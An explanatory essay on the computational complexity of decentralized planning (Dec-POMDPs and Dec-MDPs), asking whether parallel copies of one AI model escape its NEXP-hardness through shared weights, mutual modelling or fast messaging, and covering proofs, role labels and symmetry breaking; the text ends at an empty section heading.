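# Do many copies of one AI system inherit the hardness of decentralized planning?

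## The question and the planning models behind it

Decentralized planning is the problem of working out in advance how each member of a team should act when the members share one goal but see different things. Researchers in control theory and AI have studied it for decades, with robots, spacecraft and shared radio channels in mind, and have proved that no fast algorithm can solve every case. AI developers now run many copies of one model in parallel, often on a single job, and each copy has its own inputs. Such a group resembles the teams that the theorems describe, but its members are unusually alike, so someone might expect the theorems not to apply.

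Suppose an online shop has gone down and three instances of one model are repairing it. An instance is a running copy of a model, with its own context and inputs. The first instance reads the logs of the web servers, the second those of the database, and the third those of the queue that holds unprocessed payments. Each can restart a service, undo an update or wait. Some actions that are harmless alone do damage in combination. If the second instance restores the database from last night's backup just after the third has processed the waiting payments, the restored records show those orders as unpaid, and the shop charges the customers again.

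A single instance with every log and every control would face a single-agent planning problem, which is familiar but hard because logs give only partial evidence. If the logs are split among three copies of the model, the problem may become a team's, but it may not if the copies amount to a single agent acting in three places. To decide which problem the copies face, we need exact definitions of both.

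### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions by an agent that sees the full state of its surroundings. It is a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *h*⟩, where *S* is a finite set of states, including a start state, and *A* is the set of actions. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the expected reward for that action in that state. The horizon *h* is the number of decision steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the horizon.

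For the shop, a state would list everything that matters to the repair: which services are up, which software version each one runs, and what is waiting in the queue. The reward might be one point for every minute online, minus a penalty for each double charge. An instance with a complete and accurate view of the state would face an MDP.

Nobody repairing a real system has that view. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers the case where one agent sees only imperfect signs of the state. It adds two items to the tuple, giving ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *Ω*, *O*, *h*⟩, where *Ω* is a finite set of observations and *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′) is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′. One error message can have several causes, so it helps the agent to remember earlier observations. For example, a timeout after a restart suggests a more serious fault than the same timeout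 without one. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, therefore define a POMDP policy as a map from histories of observations to actions.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps. If each action produces one of two possible observations, the policy needs one entry for the first step, two for the second, four for the third, and 2^*h* − 1 in total for *h* steps. Ten steps require 1,023 entries, and twenty require more than a million. With two actions to choose from, there are 2^1,023 ways to fill in the ten-step table.

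### Several agents

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents that share one reward while each acts on its own observations. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) defines it as the tuple ⟨*I*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *T*, {*Ω*ᵢ}, *O*, *R*, *h*⟩ (some letters are changed here). *I* is the set of agents, and each agent *i* has its own actions *A*ᵢ and observations *Ω*ᵢ. The transition probabilities *T* and the reward *R* depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions at that step. *O* gives the probability of each list of observations, one for each agent. With a single agent, the model is a POMDP.

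A local policy is a rule that gives one agent's action for each history of observations the agent may have. A joint policy is the list of all the agents' local policies, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest expected total reward. For example, the second instance's local policy can include the instruction "after two timeouts and then a corrupted table, restore the backup". The value of restoring the backup depends on whether the third instance has already released the payments, but the policy can't take this into account unless the second instance learns it from a log entry or message. If the instances pooled all their observations, the problem would become a multi-agent POMDP, in which one planner can choose every action.

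*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) already models a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP and trains it on Minecraft building, web search and tool use. Each action is a whole generated response, including any message to another agent. Each agent keeps its own context and responds to its own history.

Theorists usually assume that an agent has perfect recall, meaning access to everything it has ever received, but Chen and colleagues limit the history to the length of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An instance working on a long repair may therefore have lost the early log lines on which its best local policy depends.

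### What the planning model takes for granted

A Dec-POMDP already assumes that all the agents have the same reward, so none has a reason to mislead or outbid another. Seuken and Zilberstein contrast it with the partially observable stochastic game, where each agent has a private reward. That is the only difference between the two models. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats a partially observable stochastic game with equal payoffs as the same object as a Dec-POMDP.

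Seuken and Zilberstein use an example in which two agents have trouble coordinating even though they aren't rivals. The agents share a channel that can carry one message per step. The team earns 1 when a message gets through, and 0 when both agents send at once or neither sends. Each agent sees its own buffer of waiting messages and gets a noisy signal about collisions. They have exactly the same goal, but they can still collide because neither sees the other's buffer. The hardness results already apply to agents with the same goal, so pointing out that copies of one model share a goal does not answer them.

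The second assumption is that a central planner makes the plan. Bernstein and colleagues study centralized planning for distributed agents, which has two stages. Before anyone acts, a planner with a full description of the problem computes every agent's local policy. Then each agent carries out its policy by looking up its own history in its own table. The planner does not know in advance which log lines the agents will see, only how probable each line is in each state. The hardness theorems describe how hard the computation in the first stage is, so they would hold even if every agent followed its policy perfectly.

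Central planning also avoids a difficulty that agents face when they choose for themselves. Suppose the shop recovers if exactly one of the two instances restarts the login service, and crashes again if both do. A planner picks one of the two equally good joint actions and writes it into both local policies, while two instances that each pick "an optimal plan" may pick different ones. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating a game with a common payoff as one MDP over joint actions is correct for a central planner but fails for separate learners. The MDP preserves the best achievable value but not the information about which optimum each agent will select.

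For a team of model instances, training loosely resembles the planner's stage. In the method that Chen and colleagues build on, a component called a critic reads all the agents' histories during training and estimates how well the team is doing. The critic is not used once the team is at work. In planning proper, however, the probabilities are known, and Garrido-Merchán distinguishes it from learning, where an agent has to approximate a solution from experience. The three instances are not given the probabilities of this shop's failures, so the theorems assume knowledge that the real team lacks.

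### Grading the difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. It deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, and Bernstein and colleagues state planning as one: given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number *K*, is there a joint policy that yields a total reward of at least *K*?

The measure is worst-case time, the longest that an algorithm takes on any input of a given length. A problem can be very hard by this measure and still be manageable on the inputs people care about. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is a standard hard problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun nevertheless found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of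 processing on one computer, to establish that no shorter tour exists. Solving one very large case is not the same as finding an algorithm that is fast on all cases.

Four classes of problems matter for planning:

- **P** holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, so that the worst-case time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.
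- **NP** holds the problems whose "yes" answers come with a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Jigsaws and Sudoku, the examples in MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), have this character: they can be slow to solve and are quick to check.
- **PSPACE** holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
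- **NEXP** is the exponential version of NP. A computer that guessed the right solution could check it in exponential time, which at least doubles with every fixed increase in input length.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

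Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the MDP problem is in P and that the POMDP problem is PSPACE-complete, provided that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, the Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. The long tables on the previous pages give a first idea of why the problem belongs in NEXP, since just writing down a joint policy can take exponential time.

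### What is proved about the classes

The time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s shows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. P therefore differs from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs can exist.

In the 1970s, Stephen Cook proved a version of the same theorem for guess-and-check computation, and this version separates NP from NEXP as well. The remaining separations among the four classes are conjectures. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, so a fast algorithm for POMDPs remains possible, although few researchers believe one exists. Nor has anyone proved that PSPACE differs from NEXP. The claim that a team is harder to plan for than one agent with the same imperfect clues therefore rests partly on conjecture, because the team's problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while the single agent's problem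 is only thought to have none.

AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, which could affect the hardness results discussed here. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the widely used assumption that 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial and does not carry over to NP problems in general. The post also gives a new bound, under which ordinary computation can simulate a guess-and-check procedure of *t* steps in at most about 2 to the power *t*(log log *t*)³/√(log *t*) steps.

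This helps very little with NEXP. Setting *t* = 2^*n* makes the exponent roughly 2^*n*(log *n*)³/√*n*, which is still exponential in *n*. The total therefore remains doubly exponential, the running time that Bernstein and colleagues thought most likely for Dec-POMDPs in the worst case.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP. These are algebraic analogues of P and NP, and they concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but says it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes and thinks settling P versus NP is still far out of reach. A day later, however, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described feeling, "for the first time ever", that a proof of P ≠ NP is close, in *HOLY SHIT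 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

Fortnow's argument is more specific, and another result from the same weeks supports it. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports a new lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to check whether a list contains a duplicate. The bound grows only slightly faster than the length of the list, but earlier bounds for comparable problems did not grow even that fast. Separating P from NP by counting gates would require a bound that outgrows every polynomial. If Aaronson turns out to be right, the proof that separates P from NP would also separate P from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP, but it would not change the conclusion about Dec-POMDPs.

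### Common knowledge, and three proposed escapes

What the instances can expect of one another depends both on what each one knows and on what each knows about the others' knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the web-server log and the database log both contain a warning that a shared disk is full, so the first and second instances each know about the disk. Neither knows that the other knows, so neither can count on the other to stop writing to it. If the first instance then learns from an access record that the second has opened the warning, the first knows that the second knows, but the second still doesn't know that the first does. The warning would be common knowledge if the operator had instead put it in every instance's opening instructions, along with a statement that all instances receive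 and read the same instructions.

A group of instances might avoid the hardness of team planning for three reasons. Its members share weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, so the same input gives every instance the same probabilities over responses. Each instance may also be able to infer the others' policies by working out how it would respond in their place, for example when reading the payment queue's logs. And instances can exchange messages far faster than people can, perhaps fast enough to combine all three logs before any of them acts on the database.

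## Why private observations make team planning hard

Planning for a team is hard because each member acts without knowing what the others have seen. Shared weights, known policies or fast messages can make planning easier for a group of instances only if they address this obstacle. A lone agent may also be unsure of the state, but its own history contains every observation anyone has received. It can summarize that history as a belief, which gives the probability of each state.

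The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it holds the belief *b*, takes action *a* and observes *o*. Its new probability for state *s*′ is proportional to

*O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum gives the chance that the action led to *s*′, and the first factor measures how well the observation fits that state. If two histories produce the same belief with the same number of steps left, the same plan is best after either one, so the agent needs to keep only the belief. An instance repairing the shop alone could reduce forty pages of logs to the probabilities of the possible faults without losing anything that matters to its next decision.

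Garrido-Merchán uses a one-step problem to show how this fails when there is a second agent. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, scores −10 if both enter the empty one, and loses, say, 20 points if they split up.

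Suppose the first rescuer's signal points right, so that this rescuer puts the probability of the victim being on the right at 0.8. If the partner always enters the left door, whatever the signal, then going right guarantees a split and costs 20, while going left has an expected score of −6. The rescuer should walk through the door that is probably empty. If the partner follows the signal instead, going right is worth −0.4 and going left is worth −13.6. The belief about the victim is the same in both cases, but the best door is different. To choose well, the rescuer needs the partner's rule and also a probability for what the partner has seen. (Here there is a 68% chance that the partner's signal points right too.)

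A planner who saw both signals would send the rescuers through the same door every time and score 6 on average. If each rescuer sees only their own signal, they have four possible rules: always left, always right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. Garrido-Merchán tries all sixteen pairs and finds that the best score is 0, which the rescuers get by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door. If the penalty for failing to coordinate is only 2 points, they should follow their signals and can expect 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, so the size of the penalty determines whether they are worth using.

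The difficulty grows over several steps because the partner's next action depends on everything the partner has observed so far. An agent then needs a joint belief about the state and the partner's history. If the partner reasons in the same way, its actions depend on its own belief about the first agent's history, and so on through further levels of beliefs about beliefs. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary is enough. The planner can calculate in advance how probable each combination of state and histories is, but while the team is acting, nobody knows which combination has occurred, and the agents have no shared belief to consult.

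### Counting the policies

The earlier count, for two actions and two observations, extends to any numbers. With *o* possible observations, an agent has (*o*^*h* − 1)/(*o* − 1) histories over *h* steps. If it has *a* actions to choose from each time, the number of deterministic policies, which fix one action for each history, is

*a*^((*o*^*h* − 1)/(*o* − 1)).

Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the corresponding size for a team of *N* agents, which multiplies the exponent by *N*. With two actions and two observations, the numbers are as follows:

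| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1,023 | 2^2,046 |

Garrido-Merchán counts more policies, such as 2^21 for one agent over three steps, by letting the policy also depend on the agent's own past actions. This adds nothing useful to a deterministic policy, since an agent that knows its policy and its observations can work out what it did.

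A lone agent has as many policies to choose from as one team member does, so the number of policies does not explain why teams are harder to plan for. The difference is that planning for a lone agent never requires comparing whole policies. What the agent should do after a timeout and a normal reply doesn't depend on what it would do after two timeouts, because at most one of those histories will occur and the agent will know which. A planner can therefore explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. It keeps the best action at each decision, averages over the outcomes at each observation, and reuses the memory once it has a branch's value. With two actions and two observations, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences of actions and observations over ten steps, far fewer than the 2^1,023 possible policies. The time still grows exponentially with the horizon, but the planner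 only has to hold one branch in memory, which is why the POMDP problem is in PSPACE.

A team's decisions can't be made separately like this. In the shop, the second instance's entry for "two timeouts, then a corrupted table" has to work whatever the third instance may have seen in the payment queue. The best choice depends on the third instance's entries for all those histories, and each of those entries has to work with every history the second may have. Changing one entry can require changes throughout both tables, so the planner has to choose all the entries together.

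Karabulut and Braun describe a dynamic-programming method that illustrates this difficulty. The method builds longer policies out of shorter ones and discards those it doesn't need. For a lone agent, it can record a policy's value as one number per state, but in a team it needs a number for every combination of a state and the other agents' policies. With one partner and the two actions and two observations above, that means 8 numbers per state for two steps and 32,768 for four. The method can discard a policy only if, across this whole space of combinations, there is always an alternative that does at least as well.

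### Guessing a plan and checking it

The first half of the proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows that the Dec-POMDP problem belongs to NEXP.

The planning problem is in NEXP if a procedure can guess a joint policy and check it in exponential time. The input lists every state, so the number of states can't exceed the length of the input. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, every history is shorter than the input, and a table of all histories has at most exponential length. A machine can therefore write down a joint policy, with one such table for each agent, in exponential time.

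The check needs no more guessing. With every table filled in, the team behaves like a single agent whose observation is the list of everyone's observations and whose action is the list of everyone's actions. The machine computes the belief that follows from each possible sequence of these lists, then the expected reward, and compares the result with the threshold *K*. According to Karabulut and Braun, evaluating a joint policy takes roughly the number of states times *o*^(*Nh*) operations. For two agents with two observations and ten steps, that is about a million operations per state. Checking one candidate is manageable, but there are 2^2,046 candidates.

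The argument needs the limit on the horizon because a horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write. Without the limit, a short input could require a table too long to write down in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues leave open exactly how hard the problem is for arbitrary horizons, but it is at least as hard as the short-horizon problem, which it includes. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide every case under several standard ways of scoring a run. This is already true of POMDPs, which are the special case of a team with one agent.

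### From a tiling puzzle to a team

For the other half of the proof, Bernstein and colleagues start from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. It consists of an *n*-by-*n* board, a set of tile types *t*₀ to *t*ₖ, and two lists. The list *H* contains the pairs of types that may stand side by side, and *V* contains the pairs that may stand one above the other. The question is whether there is a consistent tiling, meaning a way to fill the board with *t*₀ in the upper-left corner and only permitted pairs in adjacent cells.

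The puzzle is hard because a short description can specify an enormous board. The input gives *n* in binary, so 21 digits can specify a board with 1,048,576 cells along each side, or more than a trillion cells in all. A board that size can record a very long computation, with each row holding the contents of the computer's memory at one moment. The lists permit only legal steps from one row to the next.

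In the 2000 version of their paper, Bernstein and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP for two agents. Two cells are picked at random, and each agent sees one of them and must choose a tile type for it. Neither agent sees the other's cell. A local policy must give an answer for every cell the agent might see, so it specifies how to fill the whole board.

The process picks the cells (*i*₁, *j*₁) and (*i*₂, *j*₂) one bit at a time, tossing a coin for each binary digit of their coordinates. This takes 4 log₂ *n* tosses, or 80 for the trillion-cell board. The first agent sees the digits of *i*₁ and *j*₁, and the second sees those of *i*₂ and *j*₂. Until the tosses are over, the agents can only wait, and they receive no reward. Revealing single digits keeps the description of the Dec-POMDP short, because it needs only a few observations and the agents' histories still distinguish every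 cell. Revealing a whole cell at once would require a separate observation for each of the trillion cells.

The number of states has to stay small as well, so the state can't record which two cells came up. It holds the latest digit, a count of the digits so far, and running answers to four questions:

- Are the two cells the same?
- Is the first cell the upper-left corner?
- Is the first cell directly to the left of the second?
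- Is the first cell directly above the second?

This takes very little memory because the process goes through the digits alternating between the two cells, starting with the lowest place value. To test whether *i*₂ is one more than *i*₁, it can use the fact that adding one to a binary number turns any 1s at its end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the rest alone. For example, five is 101 and six is 110, so the pairs of digits from right to left are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The process only has to check that the pairs follow this pattern and that *j*₁ and *j*₂ agree in every digit.

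After the last toss, the first agent names a tile type *t*¹ and the second names *t*². The team gets a reward of 0 if the answers pass all four of these checks, and −1 otherwise:

1. If the cells are the same, *t*¹ and *t*² are the same.
2. If the first cell is the upper-left corner, *t*¹ is *t*₀.
3. If the first cell is directly to the left of the second, the pair (*t*¹, *t*²) is in *H*.
4. If the first cell is directly above the second, the pair (*t*¹, *t*²) is in *V*.

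The threshold *K* is zero, so the planning question is whether some joint policy never loses a point.

If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can answer from it. They then pass the checks whichever cells are chosen, and their expected reward is zero.

Now suppose that some joint policy has an expected reward of zero. Every pair of cells comes up with probability 1/*n*⁴, and no outcome has a reward above zero, so a failure on any pair would pull the average below zero. The agents must therefore pass the checks on every pair. These include the pairs in which both agents see the same cell, so their two tables must agree everywhere and give the same tiling. Every pair of neighbouring cells comes up in some run, so this tiling respects *H* and *V* throughout. It also has *t*₀ in the corner, so it is consistent.

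So a joint policy reaches the threshold exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Writing out the Dec-POMDP takes polynomial time, and its horizon of 4 log₂ *n* is smaller than its number of states. Every problem in NEXP reduces to the tiling puzzle, so a polynomial-time planner could solve them all in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

The difficulty disappears if both agents can see both cells. They could then pick two tile types that suit those cells and ignore the rest of the board, and a planner would only have to search the pairs of types for a few cases. But an agent that sees only cell (5, 3) can't tell whether its partner has the same cell, a neighbouring one or one far away, so its answer has to be right in every case. The same is true of the answer for every other cell on the board.

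### When the team sees everything between them

In the 2000 construction, some facts are hidden from both agents, including whether their cells are neighbours. These hidden facts might be what makes planning hard, in which case it would be easier to plan for a team whose members jointly see everything. This case is called a decentralized MDP, or Dec-MDP, which is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state.

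In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues' proof covered Dec-MDPs with three or more agents. They added a third agent that sees the state but can't affect anything, which makes the problem a Dec-MDP without making it easier. The two-agent case remained open until the journal version, which proves that Dec-MDPs with two or more agents are also NEXP-complete when the horizon is less than the number of states.

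The proof has to get around a conflict. The two agents between them must now be able to see how their cells are related, but an agent that learned this before answering could tailor its tile to the situation. The new process therefore compares the cells only after the agents have answered. It has five phases:

1. **Select.** For each agent, the process chooses one digit position in that agent's cell and a value for the digit. It shows the choice only to the other agent.
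2. **Generate.** The process gives each agent the digits of its own cell and forgets all but the selected ones.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type.
4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats the digits of its cell. The process works out from them how the two cells are related, and the team loses a point if a selected digit comes back wrong.
5. **Test.** The process checks the tile types against the rules of the puzzle.

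A run takes 4 log₂ *n* + 4 steps, or 84 for the trillion-cell board. As before, the question is whether some joint policy has an expected reward of zero. If a consistent tiling exists, then so does such a policy.

The converse is harder to prove because the agents could cheat in new ways, such as by misreporting their cells in the echo phase. Bernstein and colleagues show that a policy with value zero must repeat every digit correctly. An agent doesn't know which of its digits the process has kept, so any digit it misreports might be that one.

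An agent could also use the digit it has seen from its partner's cell. If that digit differs from the one in its own cell, the agent knows the partner has a different cell. If the digits match, the cells may be the same, so a policy with value zero must make each agent's answer depend only on its own cell, and both agents must give the same answer for the same cell. These answers form a single tiling.

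We still need to show that the tiling is consistent. Neighbouring cells always share a digit, since cells side by side have the same row number and cells one above the other have the same column number. The process can therefore give the agents neighbouring cells while showing each a matching digit. Both agents then answer from the common tiling, and they would lose a point if their answers formed a forbidden pair.

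Suppose the shop's monitoring lets someone with all three logs determine the exact state. A single planner that could read all three at every step would face an MDP with joint actions, which it could solve in polynomial time. With the logs split among three instances, the problem belongs to a class that is NEXP-complete. This difference in difficulty is proven, while the one between POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs depends on a conjecture.

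### Beside the single-agent problems

The results for the four models, all with a horizon below the number of states, are:

| Model | Agents | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One | The full state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One | Imperfect signs of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Two or more | The full state, but only between them | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more | Separate signs that may be imperfect even together | NEXP-complete |

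Planning for a single agent becomes harder when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment, but planning for a team stays in the same complexity class whether or not the agents' combined observations reveal the full state.

Well-developed software exists for POMDPs, so rewriting a team's problem as a POMDP would help. Exact rewritings exist, but Garrido-Merchán points out that a fast method that always produced a POMDP of polynomial size would make PSPACE, EXP (exponential time without guessing) and NEXP all equal. Few researchers expect that, so the known rewritings probably can't avoid either taking exponential time or producing an exponentially large POMDP.

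Some teams are easier to plan for because their members affect one another less. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2004 result by Becker and colleagues about agents that each fully see their own part of the world and can't influence the others' parts or observations. If the shared reward is all that connects them, planning for them is NP-complete. Three instances repairing services that never interact might come close to this case. The instances in the shop don't, because restoring the backup erases the record of payments that another instance has just processed.

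The theorem measures how hard it is to answer an exact yes-or-no question on the worst inputs, not how good the plans that people find in practice are. The worst inputs here are tiling puzzles encoded as planning problems, and a joint policy that misses the threshold by 1/*n*⁴ counts as a failure. The two rescuers' problem is also a Dec-POMDP, and anyone can solve it by trying all sixteen pairs of rules. A repair the size of the shop's has too many pairs to try, but the theorem doesn't estimate how far a quickly found plan would fall short of the best one.

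## What identical weights remove and what they leave

Instances that share weights all run the same function, but they can still follow different policies if each one's input includes a label identifying which copy it is. In that case, shared weights don't restrict the team at all. Without labels, every instance must follow the same policy, so the planner has fewer joint policies to search. The problem is still NEXP-hard, though, and the best policy left may be much worse than the best one available with labels.

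### One function can play every part

A role label is an input, such as a number in the prompt, that tells an instance which copy it is. Suppose a planner has found three different local policies for the shop, π₁, π₂ and π₃. A single function can contain all three:

*F*(*i*, history) = πᵢ(history).

*F* reads the label *i*, then looks up the history in the matching table. Three instances that run *F* with the labels 1, 2 and 3 behave exactly like three agents with separate policies. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves this in general. The paper's method attaches each agent's number to its observations, so no two agents ever receive the same input. One policy can then express any collection of individual policies, including the best collection.

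Labelled copies therefore inherit the full hardness of decentralized planning. A method that quickly found the best *F* for a team of labelled copies would also solve any Dec-POMDP quickly, because setting *i* to 1, 2 and 3 in *F* gives the three local policies. The labels can be very short, since ten bits are enough to tell a thousand copies apart.

Each instance in the shop reads a different log, so it can tell its role from what it sees and doesn't need a number. Terry and colleagues' proof covers this case too, since it requires only that the agents' possible observations never overlap.

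A trained network is more limited than *F*, because it has to learn all the roles with one set of parameters. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) describes a toy task in which each agent has to move to the landmark of its own colour. Without labels, agents that share parameters can't succeed, because their input doesn't include their colour. With labels, they have the information they need, but learning one agent's role interferes with learning another's. So labelled copies may fail to learn a joint policy that their weights could in principle express. This interference makes good plans harder to reach and doesn't reduce the difficulty of computing the best one.

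### Taking the label away

If the copies have the same prompt and the same possible observations, and nothing tells them apart, they have to follow one common policy, although they may act differently when their histories differ. For two agents with two actions, two observations and ten steps, sharing a policy cuts the number of joint policies from 2^2,046 to 2^1,023. The number that remains still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

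The tiling proof shows that the reduction doesn't help in the worst case. In that proof, the two agents avoid every penalty only if both answer from the same consistent tiling. Any pair that avoids every penalty therefore already uses one policy, so requiring identical policies rules out none of the solutions.

The argument needs one repair before it covers copies that have no label, because the timing of observations in the 2000 construction acts as a hidden label. Bernstein and colleagues reveal the digits of the two cells alternately, and the agent whose turn it isn't receives a dummy observation. An agent that gets a digit at the first step can therefore infer that it is the first agent.

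The process can remove it by tossing two coins at every step and showing each agent its own digit at the same moment. Each agent then receives 2 log₂ *n* digits in a row, with no dummies, and any history possible for one agent is possible for the other. The trillion-cell board needs 40 steps of tosses instead of 80. The state now holds the latest pair of digits, and the running checks read them in pairs. The number of states stays small but still exceeds the horizon.

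The rest of the proof carries over. A consistent tiling gives the copies a common policy with an expected reward of zero, and any common policy with that reward is a consistent tiling.

Randomizing does not avoid this. If the shared policy sometimes assigned one tile and sometimes another to the same cell, then in some runs both copies would see that cell and give different answers, which would lose a point.

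Planning for two unlabelled copies is therefore NEXP-hard. With deterministic policies it is also in NEXP, since a machine can guess the one table and check it as before. This is derived from the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, who do not state it as a theorem.

### Copies that need to differ

The tiling team loses nothing by acting alike, but many jobs require the members of a team to do different things. Suppose *n* unlabelled copies receive the same prompt, and each must pick a different one of *n* tasks. If they are deterministic, they all pick the same task. If each picks at random, the chance that all the tasks are different is

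*n*!/*n*^*n*.

No other common policy does better. The chance of success is *n*! times the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to the tasks, and that product is largest when the probabilities are equal.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a similar game, in which the first half of the team must choose one action and the second half the other. The halves may swap actions, so two of the 2^*n* joint actions succeed. The best unlabelled policy is to toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2^*n*. Labels solve both problems completely:

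| Copies | Different tasks, no labels | Two halves, no labels | Either one, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 1 |

Private observations can replace coin tosses. In an example from *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (2020), *n* identical subsystems start in random states and have to spread out, one to each of *n* states. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, any two that start in the same state move to the same state. They therefore succeed only if their starting states all differ, which again has probability *n*!/*n*^*n* when the starting states are independent.

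Identical copies lose less when partial success counts. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. Identical deterministic taxis score 1, identical taxis that each toss a coin average 1.5, and taxis with different labels, which they can use to choose different groups, score 2.

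Their theorem shows that if all copies share a strategy that no small common change would improve, then no single copy could raise the team's score by changing its own strategy, even drastically. Suppose that one copy could help by choosing some action more often, and let every copy shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that this changes exactly one copy's action is proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes two or more is of order ε². For small enough ε, the helpful single changes outweigh the effect of multiple changes, so the common change would also have helped, which contradicts the assumption. A developer who retrains only one of the two taxis therefore gains nothing, and has to change both to improve the result.

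The balance is fragile, though. If one taxi starts to favour the trip home even slightly, the other should always drive to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate games, a locally best common strategy has this weakness exactly when it randomizes. In the randomly generated games they tested, 36% to 60% of the best common strategies they found were of this kind.

Unlabelled copies sometimes do better if they don't try to take different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn a reward of 1 if they all choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* while the other nine choose *c*. Labelled robots can get the larger reward every time. Without labels, their best chance of producing exactly one *b* is about 39%, so they should all choose *a*.

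Messages alone don't solve the problem. The classic case is leader election, in which a group of machines must choose one member as leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic machines in a ring can't do this. They all start in the same state, so they send and receive the same messages and move to the same next state. This repeats every round, so if one machine declares itself leader, all the others do too at the same moment.

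For the same reason, *LoopBench* (2025), which tests language-model agents on colouring the points of a ring so that neighbours differ, leaves deterministic greedy rules out of its comparison. If every point starts red and follows the rule "change colour when a neighbour matches", the whole ring switches between red and blue forever. In one of the benchmark's baselines, points change colour only with probability 0.3, which breaks up the pattern.

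Labels and randomness are the two standard remedies. Randomness is much more useful if the copies can see the result and try again. If two copies each toss a coin every round and stop once the results differ, the probability that they still have no leader after ten rounds is 1/1,024.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) tests this directly with language models. The agents ran at a sampling temperature of zero, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, so only the wording of their prompts could make them differ. With identical descriptions, the agents succeeded in 0.7% of runs in the competitive version of a benchmark called DivvyBench. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%. The labels "leader" and "follower" worked even better, although they carry the same one bit of information. Numbers distinguish two copies but don't determine which should give way, so the copies also need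 a shared understanding of what the labels imply.

### When it doesn't matter which copy does what

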